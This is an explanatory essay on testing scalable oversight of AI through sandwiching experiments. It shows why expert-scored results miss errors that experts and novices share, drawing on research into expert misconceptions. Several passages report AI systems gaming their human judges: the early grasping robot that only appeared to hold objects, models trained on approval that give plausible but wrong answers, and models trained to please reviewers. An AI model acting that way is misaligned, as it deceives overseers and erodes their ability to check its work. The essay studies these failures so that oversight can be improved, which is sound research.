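# Mistakes that novice and expert overseers share in tests of AI oversight

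## What do expert-scored oversight experiments measure?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for reliable ways to supervise an AI system on tasks where it knows more, or can do more, than its supervisors. Researchers usually test such methods on a small scale. People without specialist knowledge supervise a model, and then specialists score the outcome or researchers check it against an answer key. The score is the share of questions on which the supervisors agreed with the specialists or the key. This can differ from the share they got right, by an amount that depends on what kinds of mistakes people make.

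### Training on human approval

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour with human feedback. In a common version, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people prefer, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will like. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a rule for success, such as giving useful health advice.

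OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 account of an early version of the method, warned that the results could be "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about which behaviour looks right. In one task, a robot was supposed to grasp objects while people judged its attempts on a screen. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the judges had a single viewing angle, so the trick earned their approval and the robot never learned the finer skill of handling things. OpenAI was able to fix this because someone noticed that the hand was empty, and it added visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

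An AI system need not intend to deceive judges to make mistakes they miss. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that a system trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. They expected advanced systems to produce answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways". Training rewards the answers judges approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same worry about research written by AI agents and reviewed by people.

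Scalable oversight is meant for when careful judges are no longer enough. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell, just from reading it, whether or how it will run. An oversight protocol is a procedure for turning a hard judgement into easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, the supervisor might question the model in a chat or judge a debate between two models.

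### Cotra's proposal

Oversight protocols are hard to test on a system that is more capable than everyone, because nobody can check the supervisors' work. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching, which uses a task that today's model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people supervise the model, as future humans would supervise a system more capable than they are, and the specialists check their work.

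*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that involve novices, a model and experts. The novices understand the task and mean well, but they lack some knowledge or skill they need to do the task reliably or to tell whether the model has done it. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably use it. The experts have all the necessary skill and judge in good faith.

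1. The researchers pick a task on which the model's ability falls between that of the novices and that of the experts.
2. The novices question, prompt or train the model with the protocol under test. They may use no help from the experts, and that includes anything the experts have already written.
3. The novices stop when they are convinced that the model performs the task well.
4. The experts come in for the first time. They review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision.
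5. The researchers revise the protocol and repeat the exercise, until they can say whether any version works and, if none does, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

Cotra's own example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of debunked research and amateur opinion. Could a group of people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book? Bowman and colleagues mention that the group might ask each question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with reasonable-sounding evidence, but they add that this is not guaranteed to work.

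Experts stay out of the experiment until step 4 because supervisors of a system that surpasses every specialist will have no specialist to ask. If a protocol relies on expert hints along the way, the experiment hasn't shown that it can work without them. The eventual aim is a protocol that novices can apply correctly on the first attempt, with nobody checking afterwards. Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user without much knowledge of software development steers a model that writes a software specification. The expert takes no part in producing it, and success is measured by how close the novice's supervision comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

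### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, were the first to test the idea, in a simplified form. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories and articles of about 5,000 words. Anyone who reads English well can answer its questions after a careful reading, so the researchers turned participants into novices by giving them only five minutes per question, too little time to read the text.

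The researchers recruited ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each task. One person in each group scored higher unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on timed QuALITY) than the model's best result. A sandwiching experiment needs participants who do worse than the model on their own, so the researchers counted only the other eight. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model, and then a different 100 without it. They could talk to the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation. They also recorded how sure they were of each answer.

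| Accuracy, % | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Novices alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Novices alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Novices with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Novices with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| "Expert" figure from earlier papers | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Novices working with the model scored much higher than either did alone, although *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that on MMLU part of the gain came from people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Bowman and colleagues presented the result as a proof of concept and did not think it justified relying on plain chat to oversee more capable systems. They also made the test easier by showing novices the correct answer after every question, which let them learn which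 tactics worked. Real overseers of a superhuman system could not do this. The feedback probably did little to inflate the scores, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

The larger departure from Cotra's design is that no expert took part. The researchers scored every answer against a key that came with the question set. They took the two expert figures in the last row from earlier papers, and both are weaker evidence than they look.

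For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students gather the MMLU questions from free online sources such as practice exams. They estimated expert accuracy without giving the test to a panel of experts. Where they had data from the real exams, they used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they call "an educated guess". Their overall estimate was 89.8%, which Bowman and colleagues round to 90%.

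The QuALITY figure comes from people who answered the questions but were not specialists. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, hired writers to compose the questions and paid other readers to answer them with no time limit. They used the majority answer as the key, and it differed from the writer's own answer on about 4% of questions. They dropped any question that had no clear majority or that most readers found ambiguous. Three new readers then answered 367 of the questions, and their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time. This "expert accuracy" therefore measures how often two groups of careful readers agreed, and it doesn't show which group had misread the story when they disagreed.

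Measured accuracy is how often the overseers' verdicts agree with the experts or the answer key, while true accuracy is how often the verdicts are right. All the percentages in the table are measured accuracy. When setting out the design, Bowman and colleagues call the experts' evaluation "an upper bound on the quality of supervision signal we can provide". That is a fair description of what people can offer today, since nobody has better judges available. But the best available judgement can still be wrong, and an experiment that uses it as the scoring standard has no higher standard for detecting its errors.

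### Four kinds of error

How much this matters depends on whether the overseers' errors are random or systematic. Random errors vary from judge to judge or from one time to the next, so the average of many judgments can be close to the truth. Systematic errors push in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove them. Ten weighings on a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy will give an average that is two kilos too high. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that enough samples will overcome noise in human judgments, but that if people get a particular question wrong every time, a protocol has to reach the answer by asking them different questions.

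The trial by Bowman and colleagues hints at both random and shared errors. When people had the model's help, combining four people's votes cut the error rate on timed QuALITY from about 23% to 14%, which suggests that many of those errors were random. On MMLU, it cut the rate only from about 25% to 22%, whereas without the model it had cut the rate from 43% to 34%. One plausible reading is that four people with different gaps in their knowledge make different mistakes, but begin to make the same ones when they all consult the same assistant. On QuALITY, they could check the assistant by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it. With four people and 100 questions per condition, this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, on the 84 MMLU questions where the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, the answer was wrong about one time in five, according to the answer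 key.

A systematic error by novices does little harm to an experiment if the scorer catches it. We can call this a gap error because it falls in the gap between what novices know and what experts know. Bowman and colleagues give an example from their trial. A novice had to identify which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The novice sensibly asked the model in separate conversations whether individual answers were true or false. The model's replies rejected authoritarian leadership and favored the democratic style. The novice chose "democratic", but the answer key listed "authoritarian", so the answer was marked wrong and the score reflected the protocol's failure on that question.

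A shared error is a systematic error that novices and experts both make on the same question. For example, Reno is further west than Los Angeles, but many people will say the opposite because Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast and Reno is inland in Nevada. A teacher who pictures the map the same way may well mark a pupil's answer of "Los Angeles" correct, and it takes an independent check, such as comparing the cities' longitudes, to show that both are wrong. The same thing could have happened with the leadership question. If whoever wrote its answer key had believed the model's claims, the novice would have scored a point for the same answer after the same conversation.

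## Why can an expert's score not reveal a mistake the expert shares?

Each shared error earns the overseers an undeserved point. Counting is enough to work out how much this can change a score, and it is simplest when each question has two possible answers.

### Yes-or-no questions

Let *e* be the share of questions the expert gets wrong, *d* the share on which the overseers disagree with the expert, and *b* the share on which both happen. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer gives the right one, so *b* is also the share on which the overseers are right and the expert is wrong.

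The overseers can go wrong in two ways. They can follow the expert into a mistake, which happens on *e* − *b* of the questions, or depart from an expert who was right, which happens on *d* − *b*. Adding these gives

true error rate = *e* + *d* − 2*b*.

The experiment measures only *d*. An independent check of the expert's answers would give *e* and *b*, but researchers usually use experts because they have no such check.

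Suppose the expert is wrong on 60 questions out of 1,000. (This figure is invented, and a real one would have to come from questions that someone can settle without asking an expert.) The overseers disagree with the expert on 50 questions, so their measured accuracy is 95%. In the best case, all 50 disagreements correct the expert's mistakes, so the overseers share only the other 10 and their true accuracy is 99%. In the worst case, all 50 are on questions the expert got right, so the overseers share all 60 of the expert's mistakes, add 50 of their own, and have a true accuracy of 89%.

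The two accuracies are both 95% if the overseers correct 30 of the expert's mistakes and share the other 30. On yes-or-no questions, measured accuracy is too high if the overseers share more than half of the expert's mistakes, and too low if they share fewer. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) found a version of this condition in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, where they asked how anyone could certify that a program sorts items into categories better than the people who label its test data. They proved that the program's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with human labels, provided that, where the label is wrong, the program is right more often than it repeats the label's mistake. They checked this on tasks for which a fixed rule generates the right answers. Agreement figures alone could not have shown whether the condition held, for the same reason that *d* alone does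 not determine *b*.

Overseers whose mistakes are independent of the expert's get a measured accuracy below their true accuracy. A group with a true accuracy of 95% would share about 3 of the expert's 60 mistakes by chance. It would disagree with the expert on the other 57, and also on 47 questions that the expert got right. Those 104 disagreements would give it a measured accuracy of just under 90%.

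Medical researchers see both distortions when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors commonly make the new test look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the older test detects only half of the people who have the disease and never raises a false alarm, while the new one detects 80%. If their misses are unrelated, the new test detects 80% of the patients the older test detected, which is its true detection rate. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%, because the patients both tests miss are counted as healthy.

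Statisticians have methods for correcting such comparisons when the reference is imperfect. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations in which every correction method performed poorly when the two tests' errors depended on each other. This was expected, since the methods weren't designed for that case.

### When better overseers score lower

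If the overseers answered every question correctly, they would disagree with the expert only on the 60 questions the expert got wrong, and they would score 94%. Overseers who copied the expert's answers would score 100%.

| Overseers | Departures from the expert | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60 | 94% | 100% |
| Copy the expert | 0 | 100% | 94% |
| Depart only where the expert is wrong | 50 | 95% | 99% |
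| Depart only where the expert is right | 50 | 95% | 89% |

A researcher who chose between two oversight protocols by their scores would prefer the one that made novices answer exactly as the expert does. Novices lose a point on a question when an improved protocol leads them to correct an error they shared with the expert, and gain a point when they adopt one of the expert's misconceptions.

Wrong labels create this problem in ordinary machine learning too. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for training software to detect when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. Based on a check of a sample, the labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a score much above that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". One person did the check by listening to 197 clips, and misjudged three of them. All seven labellers had disagreed with those three verdicts, and a second listening showed that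 the labellers were right. The best model in *TamilEOT* scores only 86%, so label errors do not yet limit it. They would matter more for an oversight protocol that brought novices close to the expert's level, which is the kind of protocol that sandwiching is meant to find.

If overseers score above the expert's own accuracy, they share some of the expert's errors. In the worked example, the overseers disagreed with the expert 50 times and the expert was wrong 60 times, so the overseers must have repeated at least 10 of the expert's mistakes. But to use this test, a researcher has to know how often the expert is wrong.

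### More than two answers

With four options, or with free-form answers, overseers who depart from a wrong expert may land on another wrong answer. A slightly different count covers every case:

true accuracy = measured accuracy − shared errors + corrections,

where shared errors are the questions on which the overseers repeat the expert's wrong answer, and corrections are those on which the expert is wrong and the overseers are right. In the example, the limits of 89% and 99% stay where they were. But if all 50 departures fall on the expert's mistakes and every one of them lands on a different wrong answer, true accuracy is 94%, where on yes-or-no questions it would have been 99%. The reversal remains as well, since overseers who are always right still score 94%.

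More options also make accidental agreement rarer. Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must agree, but if their mistakes spread evenly over three wrong options, they agree only a third of the time. Adding options therefore gives some protection against random errors, but much less against misconceptions, which tend to lead people to the same option. In the leadership question from the first sandwiching trial, anyone who believed the model's account would have chosen "democratic", however many other options there were.

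### Why adding experts does not help

One remedy is to ask several experts and combine their answers, but this reduces only their random errors. Suppose specialists estimate how many months a patient will live. Each estimate equals the truth, plus a bias that all the specialists share, plus noise that differs from one specialist to the next. When *n* of them average their estimates, the whole bias passes into the average. The noise partly cancels, and its variance (its average squared size) shrinks to one *n*th of what it was. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

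bias² + variance / *n*.

If specialists' estimates are four months too optimistic on average, with a standard deviation of six months, the mean squared error of one specialist's estimate is 16 + 36 = 52. Averaging nine specialists' estimates lowers the error to 20, and averaging thirty-six lowers it to 17, but adding more specialists can't bring it below 16. Two separate panels of thirty-six would usually come within a month or two of each other, and both would be about four months too high. The panels would agree just as closely if the bias were zero or ten months, so their agreement shows only that specialists are consistent.

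*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that people with no bias at all would be "the ultimate experts", because their guesses would centre on a value they supposedly did not know. The formula also assumes that each specialist's noise is independent of everyone else's. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) uses the same squared-error measure but allows judgements to be correlated, so part of the noise behaves like bias. For example, two specialists who have read the same misleading study will make the same mistake about a patient. For this reason, according to *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, averaging should help a large crowd a great deal when its judgements are independent and very little when they are heavily correlated.

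Forecasting researchers have tried to subtract the part of the estimates that judges have in common. In the method from *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), each judge gives an estimate and guesses the average of the others' estimates. The final estimate is three times the mean estimate minus twice the mean guess. This can work when some judges know something the others don't. If all of them hold the same misconception and expect the others to hold it too, the two means are equal and the correction is zero.

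Votes on yes-or-no questions behave in much the same way. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that real voters rarely judge independently, even if they never speak to one another, because they rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. A more realistic theorem allows for questions on which these shared influences mislead people. Under that theorem, the majority's accuracy levels off as the group grows. Its limit is the chance that the influences favour the right answer, plus half the chance that they favour neither answer.

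Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time on 940 ordinary questions and 20% of the time on 60 misleading ones. One expert gets about 858 of the 1,000 right. A majority vote of eleven gets about 940 right, and adding more experts improves that by almost nothing. On the misleading questions, however, a single expert gets about 12 right, while the majority of eleven gets fewer than one on average. Using a large panel to write the answer key therefore removes most random mistakes, but it also removes the occasional dissent that might have drawn attention to the shared ones.

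Researchers can use disagreement among experts to set an upper limit on their average accuracy. Xu and colleagues proved that the average accuracy of a large panel is at most the square root of the rate at which two of its members agree, as long as one member being right does not make the others less likely to be right. If two experts typically agree on 81% of questions, the panel's average accuracy is at most 90%. If they always agree, the limit is 100%, which does not rule out any level of accuracy.

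*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. If a panel of leading physicists had written an exam key in 1880, the key would probably have marked belief in the aether as correct, and a larger panel would have made that more likely. Physicists gave up the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

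### Answer keys and live review

In these experiments, experts either write an answer key beforehand or review the finished work. Cotra's design calls for a review, while the first trial used keys.

Experts who write an answer key in advance have not seen the model's output, so their error rate is fixed before the experiment begins and the model cannot raise it. A mistake in the key raises the score only when the novices reach the same wrong answer, perhaps because the misconception is common in the model's training texts. Researchers can also correct a key afterwards and recalculate the old scores, as *TamilEOT* did with its mistaken verdicts, but often they don't. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, unchanged in later test sets whose makers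 had treated the original answers as settled.

In a live review, the expert sees what the model wrote before giving a verdict. A good explanation may draw attention to something the expert would have missed, but a persuasive case for a wrong answer can mislead a specialist who would have answered correctly alone. The expert error rate then depends on the model. The experts' mistakes are also likely to coincide with the novices', because both groups have read the same model output, which is a common cause of their votes in the language of the jury theorems.

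*EduPanel* (2026) evaluated an AI system that rates teaching videos, and planted errors in some of the ratings shown to experts. The experts often noticed, agreeing less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time. Detection rose from 29% when the planted rating was two points off to 55% when it was four points off. The experts rarely changed their own ratings in response, but 17% of their changes on those items went in the wrong direction. These experts had their own ratings to fall back on, unlike someone who starts from the model's answer. A model trained to win the reviewer's approval would also be a harder test.

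Asking experts to write down their own answer before they see the model's would show how often the model's answer changed their minds, but it wouldn't correct the misconceptions they already had. For some tasks, nobody can write an answer key. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes crisp tasks, on which people can verify success and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. One of its fuzzy tasks is deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers testing oversight on such a question have little choice but to rely on live review.

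### Wentworth and Cotra

When Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, researchers already disagreed about how much human judgement can certify. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that such work would most likely fail by producing systems that look good to their supervisors without being good. He thought that any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was doomed, and might do harm because such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations. He praised sandwiching as the one part of the proposal that explicitly addressed this failure, assuming that experts and their data stay out of the training entirely. But he thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over from one subject to another without major conceptual progress.

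Cotra agreed with the condition about experts and said Wentworth might be right that new ideas were needed. She thought that trying to solve the problem could produce those ideas, and that so few people had tried that nobody knew how hard it was. Wentworth answered that people had been attempting something very similar for centuries. He expected a business owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who does not know what the owner wants, to produce a much worse contract than an owner with legal expertise would. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well, and hoped that AI could provide the equivalent of that year at a bearable cost. Another participant said that checking a solution is often far easier than finding one, and doubted that a model could design a room-temperature superconductor that looked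 right but did not work.

A laboratory can measure a superconductor's resistance whatever anyone believes about it. A contract is harder to check, and Wentworth's comparison relies on the owner with legal expertise to show where the other contract falls short. His argument can be extended to mistakes that this better-informed owner would also make. In a sandwiching experiment, the expert's score is also a human judgement of the work. It can catch the novices' mistakes when the expert knows something they don't, and it is fairly safe to rely on as long as nobody has trained the model to please the expert. But if the expert and the novices believe the same falsehood, the expert will approve the same mistake, and the project is again judging its success by human feedback. Wentworth's objection therefore applies to sandwiching too, to the extent that experts and novices are wrong about the same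 things. It does not apply if the answer key comes from a measurement, a proof or a later outcome.

Cotra also expected that methods which let less capable people reproduce the judgements of more capable ones would have a good chance of still working when models became slightly better than the best humans. This assumed that the tools contained none of the experts' knowledge, and that similar methods had worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented on a draft, wanted anyone making such a forecast to list the conditions that held in the experiment but might not hold outside it. One of his examples was that the model had been too weak to work out human psychology in detail.

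In a sandwiching test, novices lose points only for mistakes that someone available knows how to correct. No such person exists when the model being overseen is more capable than the best humans. Cotra's expectation depends on the protocol raising novices to the expert's level by leading them towards the truth, which could also carry them past the expert's mistakes. But a protocol might instead lead them towards whatever well-informed people find convincing. It could then score as well or better in the test while leaving the expert's mistakes in place.

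Her condition about several levels of ability partly helps to tell these apart. First-year students could oversee a model while graduate students score the results, and professors could then look for mistakes that both groups of students had made. If the protocol had corrected many of the graduate students' mistakes, that would support Cotra's expectation, although any mistakes the professors shared would still go unnoticed. Cotra proposed a comparison for share prices that avoids this limit. Researchers would train one model on feedback from professional analysts who have AI assistance, train another on actual price changes over a year, and measure how much worse the first performs.

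## Do experts keep the misconceptions and biases of novices?

Experts and novices can share a mistake only if specialist training does not correct it. Psychologists have looked for such mistakes by asking professors, doctors, judges and philosophers questions that mislead laypeople. Some of these experiments rushed the participants, while others gave them time to think. The difference matters for oversight research because an expert who writes an answer key or reviews a model's work usually has time to think.

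### Misconceptions that survive training

Children form ideas about the world long before they learn science. They may conclude that the sun is alive because it moves, and that trees are not. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) studied what happens to such ideas when people learn the scientific ones. In an experiment published in 2012 and described in Scientific American, they had 150 college students judge 200 statements as quickly as possible. Half of the statements fitted both science and intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth". In the other half, science and intuition conflicted, as in "the Earth revolves around the sun". The students had more trouble with the counterintuitive statements for 86% of the 50 concepts tested, which suggests that lessons had not replaced their early ideas.

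In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) gave the same statements to 48 older adults, including ten science professors. The table shows how much accuracy fell, and how much longer correct answers took, when a statement went against intuition.

| Older adults | Loss of accuracy, percentage points | Delay, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Not professors (27) | 20 | 0.72 |
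| Humanities professors (11) | 13 | 0.82 |
| Science professors (10) | 9 | 0.46 |

The science professors lost less than half as much accuracy as the people outside the university, so training seems to have removed much of the problem. Shtulman and Harrington gave more weight to the delay, which did not differ significantly between the groups, and concluded that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than other people. Ten professors are too few to establish that, especially since they had the shortest delay of the three groups.

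Some of the professors' mistakes may also be due to flaws in the answer key. The key marks "sound travels through foam" as false, although foam weakens sound without blocking it completely. It marks "ice has heat" as true, although physicists usually define heat as energy that passes from one body to another. Professors could lose points on such items because they know these details.

Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, tested 25 physicists on statements about physics and biology. They judged 96.3% of the physics statements correctly when the naive idea led to the right answer, but 80.6% when it led to the wrong one. For biology statements, the scores were 89.6% and 76.4%. The physicists had up to ten seconds for each statement but used only about four, because the instructions asked for both speed and accuracy. They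 might have corrected many of their mistakes with more thought, but the experiment had no slower condition to show how many.

The physicists did the task in a brain scanner. Counterintuitive statements produced more activity in frontal regions that help people hold back a first response. This fits the idea that physicists still have the naive belief and suppress it, but Allaire-Duquette and colleagues advise caution because the same regions take part in other mental processes.

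Biologists show a milder version of the same thing. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, had undergraduates and biology professors decide quickly whether words named living things. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, the professors taught at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had an average of 25 years' teaching experience. They still found plants harder to classify than animals, although the difference was smaller than among the students. They had the same difficulties as the students with nonliving things, such as rivers and trucks. Presumably all of the professors would have classified an elm as living if they'd had a moment to think.

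Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena. Some explanations wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize". Hurried scientists accepted more of these false explanations than unhurried ones. Haste had the same effect on undergraduates and other adults, who accepted more of the false explanations overall than the scientists did. In a second experiment, the scientists did no better than humanities scholars, so their advantage over undergraduates and other adults may come from long education in general.

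Teaching can improve accuracy without removing the delay. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young gave college students lessons that refuted common misconceptions, and the students then judged counterintuitive statements more accurately but no faster. Only accuracy matters for an answer key, so a professor who hesitates over a statement but judges it correctly has not made an error that a novice could share.

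### What a positive test means

Some mistakes about probability do not depend on haste. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. If someone tests positive and the doctor knows nothing about their symptoms, how likely is that person to have the disease? The most common answer was 95%, but the right answer is about 2%.

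To see why, imagine that 1,000 people take the test. One of them has the disease, and we can assume the test detects it. Of the 999 healthy people, 5% also test positive, which is about 50. Only one of the 51 people who test positive is ill, so the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease is about 1 in 51.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. It uses the prevalence (the share of people who have the disease), the sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and the false positive rate:

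chance of disease after a positive test = prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

= 0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

The original question did not state the test's sensitivity, but 95% would be wrong at any sensitivity. If the test missed some patients, it would produce fewer true positives, and the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease would be below 2%. People who answer 95% have probably noticed that 95% of healthy people correctly test negative, and concluded that 95% of positive results must be correct too. That would be about right if half the population had the disease. When the disease is rare, healthy people with false positives far outnumber the people who have it.

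Only 11 of the 60 people at Harvard gave the right answer in 1978. Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014, and 14 of 61 got it right. The 14 included two of the ten medical students and six of the 25 attending physicians, who are fully trained doctors, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. For a comparison outside medicine, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the original question to Stanford undergraduates in *Are Humans Good Intuitive Statisticians After All?* (1996), and 12% answered correctly. These samples are small, but they give little sign that practising medicine corrects the mistake.

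A much larger survey, reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It covered 553 primary care practitioners, and this time the question stated that the test had a sensitivity of 100%. The median answer was 95% among doctors still in specialist training, among attending physicians, and among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so an answer key based on the whole panel's median would have been wrong.

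The survey also covered cases that doctors see every week. A panel worked out the right answers from published studies, and some of the respondents' median estimates were far too high.

| Chance of disease, % | Doctors' median before the test | Evidence before the test | Doctors' median after a positive result | Evidence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 | 25–42 | 95 | 46–65 |
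| Breast cancer | 5 | 0.2–0.3 | 50 | 3–9 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10 | 1–4.4 | 70 | 2–11 |
| Urinary tract infection | 20 | 0–1 | 80 | 0–8.3 |

(The medians cover all 553 participants, including those who were not doctors.)

These mistakes do not all have the same cause. In the urinary case, a 65-year-old man had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty. A positive culture should multiply the odds of infection by nine, and participants' median adjustment was also ninefold, but they typically started from a 20% chance of infection instead of 1%. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those by nine gives a chance of about 8%, whereas the same calculation from 20% gives about 69%. With the heart test, participants started too high and also adjusted too much, multiplying the odds by about 21 when a positive result justifies a factor of less than three.

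Teaching the experts Bayes' rule would not have fixed the urinary case, because they would have put the wrong prevalence into it. The error also affects treatment, since 71% said they would give the man antibiotics after a positive culture. Nobody asked laypeople about these cases, so the survey shows that the experts' errors are systematic but not that novices share them. Novices who learned about medicine from doctors, or from a model trained on what doctors write, could easily learn the same errors.

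*Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* found that doctors also commit the conjunction fallacy, which means rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. In an obstetric case, this could lead them to overestimate the chance of a normal delivery and delay an urgent caesarean.

#### A clearer format

The positive-test question is easier when it gives counts of people instead of percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* explains this with a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and raises a false alarm for 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have cancer. In counts, called natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of those test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. The counts make it fairly easy to see that 9 of the 98 positive results, or about 9%, are correct.

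An early study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer raised doctors' accuracy from 10% to 46% with natural frequencies, but later studies found smaller improvements. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, gave 681 French-speaking medical students and doctors a similar problem about a COVID-19 test, randomly assigning them to see it in percentages or natural frequencies. The right answer was 26%, and 30 of the 338 people given percentages got within five points of it, compared with 72 of the 343 given natural frequencies. A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found a similar pattern across experiments with many kinds of participants, with accuracy rising from about 4% to 24%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes general agreement that it helps to show how the groups fit inside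 one another, but most people still get the answer wrong even with natural frequencies.

More than a third of the French-speaking participants answered about 90%, which was the test's sensitivity. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* notes that both medical students and professionals often make this mistake.

### Small samples, question order and random numbers

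Researchers who use statistics professionally make comparable mistakes. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1971) asked 84 people at meetings of psychologists to imagine an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result (*z* = 2.23). The respondents then estimated how likely it was that ten more people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%, and only nine respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

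A sensible answer is slightly below 50%. If the true effect is exactly as large as it looked in the first experiment, halving the sample divides the expected value of *z* by the square root of two, which gives 1.58. That is just below the 1.645 the second result would have to exceed to be significant.

In *Misinterpretations of Significance* (2002), Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss showed 113 people at German universities six false statements about what a significant result means, such as that it gives the probability that there is no real effect. Every psychology student accepted at least one statement, as did about 90% of the academic psychologists and 80% of the people who taught statistics. A later survey of 1,479 researchers and students in China, by Ziyang Lyu and colleagues (2020), also found that most people misread such results, whatever their degree, field or career stage.

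The survey by Lakhlifi and colleagues shows that the benefit of training can be narrow. Clinicians with a background in mathematics or substantial research experience did better than other clinicians on questions about statistical significance, but no better on the positive-test problem.

Experts can also be tested on questions with no agreed answer, as many questions in philosophy are. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people read moral puzzles. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. The order changed people's verdicts, and it affected professional philosophers about as much as other academics and the general public. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed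 afterwards.

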